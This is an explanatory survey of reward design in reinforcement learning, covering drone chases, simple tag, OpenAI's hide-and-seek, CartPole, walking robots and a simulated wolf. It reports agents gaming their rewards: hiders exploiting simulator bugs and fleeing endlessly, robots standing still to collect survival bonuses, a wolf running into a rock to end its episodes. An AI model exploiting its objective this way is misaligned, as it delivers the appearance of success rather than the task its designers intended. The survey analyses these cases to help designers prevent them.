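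*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent drone study, also rewards the evader for getting out of sight. The pursuer can see a 60-degree cone extending 3 metres ahead. An evader inside the cone receives 6 plus its distance in metres, and one outside it receives 12. A separate penalty starts 30 cm from each side wall and reaches 9 per step at the wall, which cancels most of the reward for hiding there.

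In runs where both drones always trained against the latest opponent, Tang and colleagues periodically tested the evader against the same hand-written pursuer. That pursuer had the evader in view 9.5% of the time at first, about 4% early in training and 12.3% by the end. The reward had not changed. The evader had apparently adapted to its current opponent and become worse against the hand-written one.

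### How a distance reward can lead into a corner

A distance reward is meant to guide learning, but it can also change which policy is best. Suppose γ is 0.99, capture costs 10 and the pursuer is 2 metres away. The evader can circle in the open, staying 2 metres away, and the pursuer will never catch it. Or it can run into a corner. In that case the gap grows by 0.1 metres per step for 60 steps, reaching 8 metres. The pursuer then approaches at 0.1 metres per step, blocks the way out and catches the evader at step 140. The returns are:

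| Reward, in addition to the capture penalty | Circling in the open | Running into the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per step | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 per metre of distance on each step | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| 0.1 per step plus a potential-based distance reward | 9.8 | 4.9 |

With the plain distance reward, the evader's best choice is to run into the corner, because it collects large rewards along the way and discounting reduces the eventual penalty from 10 to 2.4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.998, it would do better to stay in the open, where the distance rewards would be worth 100, compared with at most 62 in the corner.

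The last row uses the potential-based form from the worked example, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. Here the potential Φ is 0.1 times the distance:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes two kinds of distance reward. A direct reward equals the current value of Φ, while a potential-based reward depends on how much Φ improves. With the potential-based reward, the evader receives about 0.1 for gaining a metre on the pursuer and loses about 0.1 when the pursuer regains it.

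To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of N steps. Each potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(N−1) F_(N−1) = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the evader does next, so if the final term is zero, shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount (0.2 in the table). In an endless chase, the final term vanishes as long as Φ is bounded, because γ^N shrinks toward zero.

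Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added shaping reward is safe in every task. A different form may work in a particular task, but the designer needs to know more about that task to be sure. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a well-known failure in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for moving toward the goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on each lap. With a potential-based reward, moving away from the goal would have cancelled the gain.

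Because of the final term, Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added the condition that the potential be zero when an episode ends. The worked example uses this condition. A potential based on distance nearly meets it at capture, when the distance is close to zero, but the potential may be far from zero when the evader leaves the arena.

Suppose a designer adds a potential of 5 per metre of distance from the pursuer to the reward in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*. An evader that leaves the arena when it is 3 metres from the pursuer keeps a final potential of 15, which more than offsets the exit penalty of 10. Leaving then earns more than any chase that would end in capture within about 11 seconds. Setting the potential to zero outside the arena removes this incentive.

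A timeout needs different treatment if the algorithm bootstraps. Shaping lowers the true value of each state s by Φ(s), so the estimate that the algorithm adds at the cut-off is lower by Φ(s_N). This cancels the final term, so the potential should keep its usual value at the cut-off. If the algorithm doesn't bootstrap, the potential at the cut-off has to be zero.

Potential-based shaping does not guarantee that training will find the best policy. A poor potential can still mislead an agent early in training, and with discounting and imperfect value estimates the agent may take a long time to recover.

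Gavin and colleagues, Gonultas and Isler, Bajcsy and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all reward the evader for the distance itself. None of the evader distance rewards in this section are potential-based, so they could change which policy is best. It is unclear whether they did, though the evader that trapped itself in corners is a plausible case.

### Controlled comparisons of rewards

These papers report reward designs that produced capable evaders, but their experiments compare factors other than reward. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* and Tang and colleagues compare ways of choosing training opponents. Gavin and Bronz do the same and also test whether a policy should command velocities or control thrust and rotation more directly. Bajcsy and colleagues compare kinds of evader, and Gonultas and Isler vary speed and vision. Gavin and colleagues compare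 their learned drone policies with hand-written ones.

The papers' reasons for including or omitting a reward term are therefore mostly design arguments or observations from development. For example, the evader's tendency to stay close to the walls is a useful warning for other designers, but the papers don't measure how much the buffer zone changed the evader's survival time or capture rate.

A direct test would be to train some evaders with a step reward alone, some with an added distance reward, and some with a potential-based version of that distance reward, keeping the arena, training opponents and discount factor the same. Their survival times could then be compared against pursuers that none of them had faced. The test need not take much computing, since Gavin and colleagues trained a pursuer and an evader together in about 95 minutes on a single graphics card.

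## Tag and hide-and-seek, where being caught does not end the game

A game of tag continues after the pursuer touches the evader, unlike the drone chases, where one capture ends the episode. The evader can get away and be touched again, so survival time doesn't measure how well it did. The share of the game it spends free is a better measure.

### Counting the steps in contact

Suppose every episode lasts H steps. The evader earns r on each step it is free and loses p on each step a pursuer touches it. If contact takes up C steps in total, then

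return = r(H − C) − pC = rH − (r + p)C

The term rH is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with the fewest expected steps in contact, whatever the sizes of r and p. The ratio of penalty to step reward doesn't affect which policy is best here, though it could in the earlier chase with a time limit. Even a step reward of zero would give the same best policy. Discounting gives early contact more weight than late contact, but the ratio still doesn't matter.

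Suppose an evader has 100 steps, with r = 1 and p = 10. It can retreat to a corner, where the pursuer arrives after 60 steps and holds it for the other 40. Or it can dash past the pursuer, in which case it is free for five steps, in contact for two, and free for the remaining 93.

| Rule | Dash past the pursuer | Retreat to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Capture ends the episode | −5 | 50 |
| Play goes on | 78 | −340 |
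| Play goes on, penalty only | −20 | −400 |
| Play goes on, penalty only, γ = 0.95 | −15.1 | −8.0 |

The dash loses 55 steps of survival if capture ends the episode, but it saves 38 steps of contact if play continues. When play continues and a failed dash means contact for the last 95 steps, dashing is still better as long as it succeeds more than about 59% of the time.

The last row shows how discounting can reverse this. With γ = 0.95, a step of contact 60 steps from now counts less than 5% as much as one now, so 40 such steps count for less than two early ones. Raising the penalty would not change the evader's choice, but raising γ to 0.998 would, because the dash would then score about −20 and the retreat about −341.

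A fixed episode length also removes the incentive, described earlier, to run into the pursuer when the net reward per step is negative. Because the episode continues after capture, being caught adds to the agent's penalties instead of ending them.

The designer might instead apply a penalty P only when contact begins. The return is then r(H − C) − PN, where N is the number of captures, and the ratio of P to r matters again. Without a step reward, an evader in contact with the pursuer has no reason to break free, because staying adds no further penalty and escaping risks another capture.

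### Simple tag

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) tests its training method on a predator-prey task now called simple tag. Slower predators work together to chase faster prey around large obstacles. Each collision rewards the predators and penalizes the prey.

The exact numbers are in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag*. By default, three predators with a top speed of 1.0 chase one prey with a top speed of 1.3 for 25 steps. The play area is a square that extends 1 unit from the centre in each direction. With the prey at position (x, y), its reward on each step is

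−10 × (number of predators touching it) − b(|x|) − b(|y|)

The function b is a boundary penalty:

- b(u) = 0 if u is below 0.9
- b(u) = 10(u − 0.9) if u is between 0.9 and 1
- b(u) = e^(2u − 2) if u is 1 or more, up to a maximum of 10

There is no step reward, so the prey's best possible score is zero. The program checks for contact on every step, so a predator that stays in contact for five steps lowers the prey's score by 50. These numbers may differ slightly from those of 2017, because the Farama Foundation's *MPE* mentions minor fixes to OpenAI's original code, some of them to make rewards consistent.

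The boundary penalty is there because the square has no walls. According to the code's documentation, it keeps the prey from running "to infinity". Without it, a prey that got clear of the predators could run in a straight line, and the gap would keep widening because the prey is faster. Its score from then on would be zero, so this would be an optimal policy.

The boundary penalty discourages the prey from leaving the square but doesn't prevent it. At 1.2 units from the centre along one axis, the prey loses about 1.5 per step, so it loses less in six steps there than in one step of contact. A cornered prey should therefore sometimes step outside. The predators have no boundary penalty, so they can follow it without losing reward.

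The code also includes an optional distance reward, off by default, that gives the prey 0.1 per unit of distance from each predator. With three predators far behind, this would add 0.3 per unit. Once the gap passed about 33 units, the distance reward would exceed the maximum penalty for running off along one axis, and each further step away would raise the prey's score. A 25-step episode is too short for the prey to get that far, but switching on the distance reward and lengthening the episodes might bring back the behaviour that the boundary penalty was meant to prevent.

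In Lowe and colleagues' experiments, predators touched the prey far less often when the prey was faster. They trained both sides with DDPG, the method used for some of the SELFish fish, and with MADDPG, their own extension of it. In MADDPG, each agent's value network also sees the other agents' observations and actions during training. When the prey was 30% faster than the predators, the average number of touches per episode ranged from 9.4 to 16.1, depending on which method trained each side. When the prey was twice as fast, the averages ranged from 0.2 to 0.41.

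If touches were counted as in the current code, once per predator per step, 11 touches could mean many brief captures or one long one. Apart from discounting, the total reward is the same in both cases, although a designer might value them differently.

The prey's score during training is also hard to interpret, because the predators are learning too. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes a "constant tug-of-war" in simple tag. The predators' scores rise as they learn to cooperate, then fall as the prey learns to dodge. A prey whose score is dropping may be playing better against stronger predators.

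### Newer versions of tag

*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) still uses the ±10 rewards and the boundary penalty, but other recent studies have changed the rules. In *TransAM* (2025), the prey gains 1 when a single predator catches it and loses 1 when several do, and the predators receive the opposite. Reaching the boundary costs the prey 10. The capture rule makes the predators cooperate, since a lone predator loses by making a catch, but it also gives the prey a reason to let exactly one predator catch it instead of evading them all.

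Mi and colleagues gave the arena either wrap-around edges or solid walls. Solid walls make endless flight impossible, so the small wall penalty described earlier only has to discourage the prey from staying against them.

Some newer versions test only the pursuers. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) brings tag to real robots and rewards the pursuing team for each tag, while the prey follows a fixed rule of moving as far as it can from the nearest robot. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), language models try to surround a prey on a grid. Each capture adds 1 to their score, and the prey then reappears in a place with few threats nearby.

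That last rule would cause a problem if the prey were learning. Capture would move the prey from a dangerous place to a safe one, so if the capture penalty were small enough, the prey would benefit from letting the pursuers catch it whenever it was in danger.

Gavin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of rule for their drones. Capture in the net counts as a catch, but an ordinary collision between the drones doesn't end the episode. Instead, both drones receive a continuous penalty, which lets them gradually learn to avoid collisions while they keep practising the chase.

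### OpenAI's hide-and-seek

In hide-and-seek, the pursuers only have to see the evaders. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). The agents moved around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. They could grab the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

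Every episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, or 96 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Without discounting or other penalties, each hider's total reward is therefore 144 − 2S, where S is the number of those 144 steps on which at least one hider is in view.

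A hider that a seeker has spotted can recover by getting out of sight again. Unlike the SELFish reward, this one also gives each hider a reason to protect its teammates, because the whole team loses reward when a seeker sees any one of them.

The discount factor was 0.998, so at the start of an episode, a reward that arrives just after the preparation phase has more than 80% of the weight of an immediate one. With a discount factor of 0.95, which Lowe and colleagues used, the hiders would have almost no incentive to prepare.

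Agents also received −10 for going too far outside the play area, beyond an 18-metre square. The penalty presumably applied on every step outside that square, because a single −10 would hardly deter a hider that could gain up to 288 points by staying out of sight instead of in view.

### Six strategies from one reward

The agents played against each other and learned by PPO. Their strategies changed in six stages:

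| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training | Relies on a flaw in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start | No |
| Building forts from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million | No |
| Climbing into forts with ramps | Seekers | About 100 million | No |
| Locking ramps far from the fort | Hiders | About 110 million | No |
| "Surfing" on boxes | Seekers | About 380 million | Yes |
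| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | Later | No, but it counters one |

The reward depends only on what the seekers can see, and the agents received no reward for using boxes or ramps. Building forts became worthwhile for the hiders because the seekers had learned to chase them, which in turn made ramps useful to the seekers. The best response to the other team kept changing even though the reward formula stayed the same.

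The strategies the agents learned also depended on the training setup. The default setup took 132.3 million episodes, over 34 hours, to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. Versions that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached that stage. With one agent on each team and no walls, training produced only two stages, and in most of these versions the hiders ran away using boxes as moving shields.

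The hiders' score kept falling even after they learned to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues think this happened because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them. In the same preparation time, two hiders locked 25% more boxes than one, and three locked 36% more.

### Running away and exploiting the physics

In early versions of the game, the space had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that the hiders picked up a wall and ran backward with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They had a head start, so they always won. The designers added walls around the play area and the penalty for leaving it.

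Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's account, reports that hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only "in rare cases". The two versions may describe different builds of the game, or the strategy may have been hard to discover but unbeatable once learned.

In an endless space, running away earns the highest possible score, so it follows directly from the reward and doesn't depend on a fault in the physics. The designers wanted the agents to hide within a limited area, but neither the original reward nor the original space included that limit. A wall could set the limit, and so could a large enough penalty for leaving the area, as in simple tag.

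Other behaviours do depend on faults in the physics:

- Box surfing. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this even when the agent was off the ground. A seeker could use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, grab the box and push itself along, carrying the box with it to the hiders' fort.
- Removing ramps. Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at an angle that forced it through the wall, where the seekers could not reach it.
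- Launching off ramps. Seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could throw themselves upward.

The reward encourages exploits such as box surfing and pushing ramps through the wall, but it isn't the problem, because the designers did want seekers to get into forts and hiders to keep ramps away from them. Locking a ramp in a distant corner serves the same purpose as pushing it through the wall and earns the same reward. Penalizing surfing would require a reliable way to detect it, whereas letting agents push themselves only when they are on the ground would prevent it directly.

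### Changing what the hiders protect

Baker and colleagues also tried giving hiders extra points for food, but only while the whole team was out of sight. The hiders learned to build their forts around the food. In another version, the food moved to a new place within a central square each time a hider ate it, so the hiders needed a fort big enough to cover the whole square. They learned to build one when the square's sides were a fifth as long as those of the play area. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. This may have been the best policy, if a larger fort was too hard to complete in time, or training may have failed to find a better one.

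A third version dropped the reward for hiding. Seekers earned 3 points for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, which suited the reward because trapped seekers can't collect food. The hiders were exploiting a rule of the game rather than a fault in the physics, since the rule kept seekers from moving themselves but let hiders push them.

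Hiders in this version lost 1 point per step for being too close to the outer wall, normally only after the preparation phase. With that timing, they needed about 70 billion samples of experience to learn the trap, compared with 35 billion without the penalty and 140 billion when it applied throughout the episode. When it applied throughout, they still trapped the seekers, but they did so by staying near the centre and using a long box to push them into the corner.

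### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents that already knew about objects and tools from pretraining on web data. One hider prepares the scene and then hands control to one seeker, so the hider can't run away once the search begins. The agents see only computer-generated images from their own viewpoint and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side learns by reviewing its attempts and writing notes for the next round, rather than by adjusting a policy network to increase a reward.

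The hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within about 20 games), and the seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10 (within about 50). In 2019, the same strategies took 25 million and 100 million episodes to appear. Chi and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison of efficiency, because the 2019 agents started with no knowledge. The pretrained model's training data may even have included accounts of the original experiment, since descriptions of its forts and ramps are easy to find online. The result suggests that much of the training in 2019 went into discovering that boxes and ramps were useful, but a test with unfamiliar tools would be stronger evidence.

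## Balancing poles and walking robots rewarded for not falling

In a balancing task, a fall ends the episode just as capture ends a chase. The task has no pursuer, so researchers can compare rewards without an opponent that changes as it learns.

### Two rewards for balancing a pole

The best-known balancing task uses a cart on a short track, with an upright pole hinged to the cart. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far or the cart reaches the end of the track. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) trained a pair of simple neuron-like units on this task, which gave feedback only at failure. One unit chose the pushes. The other, an early form of value network, learned to predict failure, and its predictions gave the first unit some feedback at every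 step. Within 100 attempts the pair could keep the pole up for more than 60,000 steps.

The common software version today is CartPole, part of Gymnasium. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent receives +1 for every step, including the one on which it fails. The episode terminates if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and the software truncates it after 500 steps. An option named after Sutton and Barto instead gives 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the failing step.

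With discounting and no time limit, both rewards favour the same policies, as the worked example of the chase showed. For γ = 0.99, an episode of T steps returns 100(1 − 0.99^T) under the first reward and −0.99^(T−1) under the second, so

return with +1 per step = 100 + 99 × (return with −1 at failure)

Without discounting, the 500-step limit could make the two rewards rank imperfect policies differently. But a policy that always balances for 500 steps is best under both.

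George Washington University's lecture *Addressing Sparse Rewards* presents the −1 version as the sparse one. But in the default version, the agent can learn that failure is bad only because no rewards follow it. Suppose all its value estimates start at zero and it learns by one-step bootstrapping. The target after an ordinary step is then 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, and the target after a failing step is also 1, so the agent can't learn from the first failure that failing is worse. With the −1 version, the first failure gives a target of −1, compared with 0 for an ordinary step.

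### What the agent assumes about moves it has not tried

Starting values also affect which moves the agent tries. As in the chase, an agent whose table starts at zero tends to repeat its first moves if the reward is +1 per step, and to try others if it is −1 at failure. Suppose the pole leans right and the agent mistakenly pushes the cart left. With +1 per step, the entry for "left" rises toward its true value, perhaps 10 if the pole falls about ten steps later. Pushing right might be worth nearly 100, but the agent will discover this only when it makes a random move.

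If we use the formula linking the two returns to replace each entry Q in the +1 table with (Q − 100)/99, every Q-learning update becomes the corresponding update for the −1 reward. A starting entry of 0 becomes −1.01. So an agent trained with +1 per step makes the same moves as an agent trained with −1 at failure whose table starts at −1.01, given the same random choices and bootstrapping at the time limit. In that second table, every untried move starts with a value slightly below that of immediate failure, which is −1.

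Starting the −1 table at zero is equivalent to starting the +1 table at 100, the value of balancing forever. A designer can therefore keep the +1 reward and still get the exploration of the −1 reward by using high starting values, a technique called optimistic initialisation. But the agent then spends time testing poor moves before it rules them out.

### Shifting every reward by a constant

Sun, Han and colleagues extended this reasoning to neural networks in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022). In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to every true value. A new network's estimates are usually near zero, so a negative b makes them too high, which encourages exploration, and a positive b makes them too low, which makes the agent stick to what it knows. The argument assumes that the estimates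 for unfamiliar moves stay near zero during training, but a network can change its estimate for one move while learning about another.

Several experiments fit this account. In a maze with a single reward of +1 at the far corner, a negative shift helped Q-learning more than an exploration method that rewards visits to rarely seen places did. The shift made little difference in small mazes, where random moves were enough to find the goal. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm, the usual reward is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues changed this to +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the arm learned much more slowly.

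In a set of small navigation tasks, reward shifts between −1 and −2.5 sped up learning, but much larger negative shifts slowed it because they made the agent so optimistic that it explored too much. Positive shifts helped when the agent had to learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. Such an agent can't test untried moves, so assuming they are bad is safer.

The result closest to a survival task came from Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. Earlier agents that did well had earned about 5 per step, so Sun and colleagues tried shifts of −5 and +5. Over eight runs, the negative shift raised final performance by 60%, while the positive shift slowed learning and lowered the final score. This supports the exploration explanation less strongly than it appears to, because a shift of −5 also changes how much the robot gains by staying up.

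### Subtracting the average reward

In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) let the agent find the shift itself. The agent keeps a running estimate of its average reward and subtracts it from every reward. They designed the method for tasks that never end, where a state's value is roughly the average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus a smaller amount that depends on the state. Only the smaller amount matters for choosing actions.

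One of their examples is a loop of three states in which the agent earns +3 on one of the three moves, for an average of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the average from each reward changes these values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. An error of about 2% in the original values could hide the difference between the best and worst states, which makes up almost all of the centred values.

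The effect was large in a test where a Q-learning agent decided which jobs to admit to a set of servers:

| Typical learned value | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 4.78 | 26.57 | 267.91 | 1434.47 |
| Centred Q-learning | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Standard Q-learning performed worse as γ approached 1, but the centred version did not. Naik and colleagues then added a constant (−8, −4, 4 or 8) to every reward, which does not change how policies rank by average reward in a task that never ends. The added constant greatly changed how fast standard Q-learning learned but barely affected centred Q-learning.

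Survival tasks end, and centring can then remove the agent's reason to survive. In the default version of CartPole, every reward is 1, so the average is 1, every centred reward is 0, and all policies would score the same. Naik and colleagues warn similarly about a maze with −1 per step, where centring would remove the reason to hurry. They accept that shifts like those of Sun and colleagues can help in some tasks that end, but they don't expect them to help in general.

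In a preliminary experiment, they avoided the problem by removing the endings from six simulated robot tasks. A robot that fell beyond recovery received a large penalty and returned to a starting position, and the task continued. This is closer to tag, where play continues after a catch, than to a chase that ends at capture. The robot keeps earning a constant step reward after a fall, so only the penalty gives it a reason to stay up. Over ten runs per task, centring improved PPO slightly on all six robots, with the largest gain on Humanoid.

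### Robots that stood still for a thousand steps

A walking robot has to move forward as well as stay up. Its reward usually combines its forward speed, a penalty for effort and a step reward for not having fallen, which robotics papers call a survival bonus. The robot can earn the whole bonus by standing still, with almost no risk of falling.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) ran into this problem in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, using a method without a neural network or value estimates. Their policy multiplies the robot's state by a table of weights to get the forces at its joints. The algorithm picks a random change to the weights, runs an episode with the change added and another with it subtracted, and moves the weights toward the better version. It tries many random changes at a time and scores each version by its total reward over an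 episode.

In the standard Humanoid task, the survival bonus is 5 per step, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. On the robots with a survival bonus, the search found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues think these policies were probably local optima. Their later results support this view, because their best Humanoid policies walked and averaged more than 11,500. The reward therefore favoured walking over standing, but the earlier search had failed to find a walking policy.

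Walking was hard to find because a robot that walks well but falls early scores less than one that stands still. A score of 11,500 is about 11.5 per step, of which 5 is the bonus. A robot that walks equally well but falls after 200 steps scores about 2,300, less than half the 5,000 it would get by standing still. It has to last about 435 steps to do better than that. A small change to the weights of a standing policy is unlikely to produce a robot that walks well for that long, and changes that make the robot lean forward and fall early lower its score.

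Mania and colleagues subtracted the survival bonus during training but included it in the final scores. Without the bonus, standing still earns slightly less than zero because of the penalty for effort, while the robot that walks for 200 steps and falls earns about 1,300. A robot that walks well still has a reason not to fall, because falling ends its rewards for moving forward.

With this change, they trained each robot from 100 random seeds. About 70% of runs succeeded for each robot except the two-legged Walker2d, for which only 20% did. Some Humanoid runs produced strange gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backward and swirling.

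The bonus had also made earlier results hard to interpret. Researchers often report how many episodes an algorithm needs to reach a chosen score. For Humanoid, one group had chosen 2,500 and another 5,280. A robot that never takes a step easily passes the first score and comes within about 300 points of the second. Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead.

Their account suggests another explanation for Sun and colleagues' Humanoid result. If that version of the task had the usual bonus of 5 per step, the shift of −5 cancelled it exactly. Earlier agents had also averaged 5 per step, which is about what a robot gets for standing still. The 60% improvement may therefore have come partly from removing the reward for standing, as well as from any effect on exploration.

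### Survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Removing the bonus does not always help. Reda and colleagues, who ran the time-limit experiment described earlier, also trained a two-legged robot called Walker2D with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. The robot was also rewarded for moving forward and penalized for effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits. They trained ten robots for each bonus with TD3 and tested them all without the bonus, so that a larger bonus could not directly raise the test score.

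The robots trained with the software's default bonus of 1 scored far higher than both other groups. Those trained with no bonus fell forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced but never took a step.

To see what the bonus does, suppose walking earns 1.5 per step on top of the bonus and standing earns nothing extra, with γ = 0.99 as in the experiment. The table gives the discounted returns:

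| Survival bonus | Standing still | Walking and never falling | Walking, with a fall after 100 steps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 150 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 250 | 126 |
| 5 | 500 | 650 | 327 |

Walking without falling is best under every bonus, by a margin of 150. But a walker that falls about once in 100 steps does better than a standing robot when the bonus is 1 and much worse when it is 5. The walker breaks even at 66 steps between falls with the smaller bonus and 330 with the larger one. A large bonus therefore doesn't change the best policy, as long as the robot is physically able to walk that reliably, but it makes that policy harder to reach through small improvements.

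Agents trained without the bonus probably fall for a similar reason. Early in training, an agent is penalized for effort on every step and can't yet move well enough to gain much reward. Lunging forward briefly gives it a reward for speed, and the fall then stops the penalties. Reda and colleagues describe both falling forward and standing still as local optima, so in their view neither was the best policy for its reward.

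With the default bonus, a robot can also get stuck standing still. In another experiment, Reda and colleagues had the policy choose target joint angles instead of forces. This makes standing very easy to learn, because a constant set of angles is enough to hold the pose. They got Walker2D to walk without changing the reward, by starting its early training episodes in a much wider range of poses. Once it had learned a basic gait, they went back to the normal starting pose.

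Robots trained without the bonus walked in Mania and colleagues' experiments but fell in Reda and colleagues'. Random movement may explain the difference. Mania and colleagues suggest that designers added the bonus to help policies that choose actions partly at random, since constant random jolts make it hard to stay upright. Their own method has no such jolts, whereas Reda and colleagues added noise to every action during training.

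However, Sun and colleagues also used TD3 on Humanoid, where subtracting 5 per step helped. The size of the bonus probably matters too, because 5 per step may have been too much for Humanoid while 1 was about right for Walker2D. The robots, simulators and implementations also differed, so separating these explanations would require testing several bonuses on the same robot with both algorithms.

### Survival terms in current robots

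Designers of humanoid robots still use a survival bonus in 2026. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot and for the smaller Unitree G1. First, a teacher policy learns by PPO to imitate recordings of people walking, running and turning, and a second policy learns to copy the teacher from less information. The second policy then continues to learn by PPO, still imitating the recordings in some simulations and following random commands for speed and direction in others.

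The reward in both stages has a term for matching the recording or the command, a term for smooth and physically reasonable movement, and a positive constant for each step. Zhang and colleagues say the constant is for "discouraging premature termination".

The rest of their design makes it hard to collect this bonus by standing still. During imitation, an episode ends if the robot strays too far from the recording, so a robot that stands while the recorded person walks soon loses the bonus. When the robot later follows commands, there is no recording to stray from, but by then it can already walk, and it starts each episode from a recorded pose that suits the command.

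Another reason to keep the survival bonus is that it can hold the total reward per step above zero. Humanoid rewards often include many small penalties, which are largest while the robot is still clumsy. Suppose a robot early in training receives 0.2 per step for following its command and loses 0.5 for jerky movement. With γ = 0.99, continuing this way forever is worth −30, while falling immediately is worth 0. The easiest way for the robot to improve its return is to fall sooner, just as the evader did best to run into its pursuer when the step penalty was too large. A survival bonus of 0.5 raises the net reward to 0.2 per step and the value of continuing to 20. A penalty of more than 30 for falling would also make staying up better, but the designer would have to increase it if the discount factor or the other penalties went up.

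A designer can get the same result without a separate bonus by making every term positive. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, did this for a four-legged robot. Each term in their reward has the form

w · exp(−p)

where w is the weight of the term and p measures an error, such as the difference between the robot's actual and intended height. A perfect step earns the full weight, and a large error brings the term close to zero but never below it. The ten weights add up to 1.25, so every step before a fall earns between 0 and 1.25. A fall ends the episode with a reward of −10.

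Only 0.25 of the possible 1.25 depends on forward speed, so a robot could earn most of the reward by standing still. But the learned policy just adjusts a hand-designed controller that can already trot, so it doesn't have to discover walking by trial and error.

The discount factor is 0.995, so a robot that walks perfectly would earn about 250 in discounted future rewards. Falling forfeits those rewards, and the penalty of 10 adds little to that loss. The penalty matters more at the start of training. A clumsy robot that earns only 0.05 per step would lose about 10 in future rewards by falling, so the penalty doubles its loss.

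## The simulated wolf that ran into a rock

A clumsy walking robot can score higher by falling early if its penalties outweigh its rewards. A simulated wolf that had learned to end its own episodes for much the same reason went viral in China in 2021. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, tells the story from an article by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan.

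The wolf was supposed to hunt sheep. It gained 10 points for catching one and lost 1 point for running into a rock, which killed it. It also lost 0.1 points for every second it took to catch a sheep. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and running into the rock instead. It lost fewer points that way than by chasing sheep and failing to catch them.

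Many people on the social network Weibo saw their own burnout in the wolf. One compared the wolves to temporary workers who lose their youth chasing promotions they will never get. In this reading, the rock stood for *tangping*, or "lying flat", which means refusing overtime and opting out of a competitive society. Others questioned the designers' choice of rewards.

### When hitting the rock pays

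Suppose a chase always lasts 60 seconds, whether or not the wolf succeeds. The time penalty then adds up to 6. Without discounting, a wolf that catches a sheep with probability p scores 10p − 6 on average, while one that hits the rock immediately scores −1. Chasing is better only if p is above 50%.

The required probability depends heavily on how long the chase lasts:

| Length of the chase | Chance of a catch needed to beat the rock |
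|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Any chance above zero |
| 30 seconds | 20% |
| 60 seconds | 50% |
| 90 seconds | 80% |
| 110 seconds or more | Not even a certain catch is enough |

The wolf needs a lower chance of success if its successful chases are short. If a catch takes 20 seconds and a failed chase lasts the full 60, the catch scores 8 and the failure scores −6, and the wolf needs about a 36% chance of success.

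An untrained wolf catches almost nothing, so it scores close to −6 by running around for a minute. Hitting the rock raises its score by 5 and takes much less skill than catching a sheep. This also explains how the wolf could get worse at hunting as its score improved. A wolf that catches a sheep in 20% of 60-second chases scores −4. If it gives up hunting and runs into the rock, it scores −1.

### Too little training

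One of the designers, Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too few training iterations. When the designers trained the wolf for longer, it eventually learned to catch sheep.

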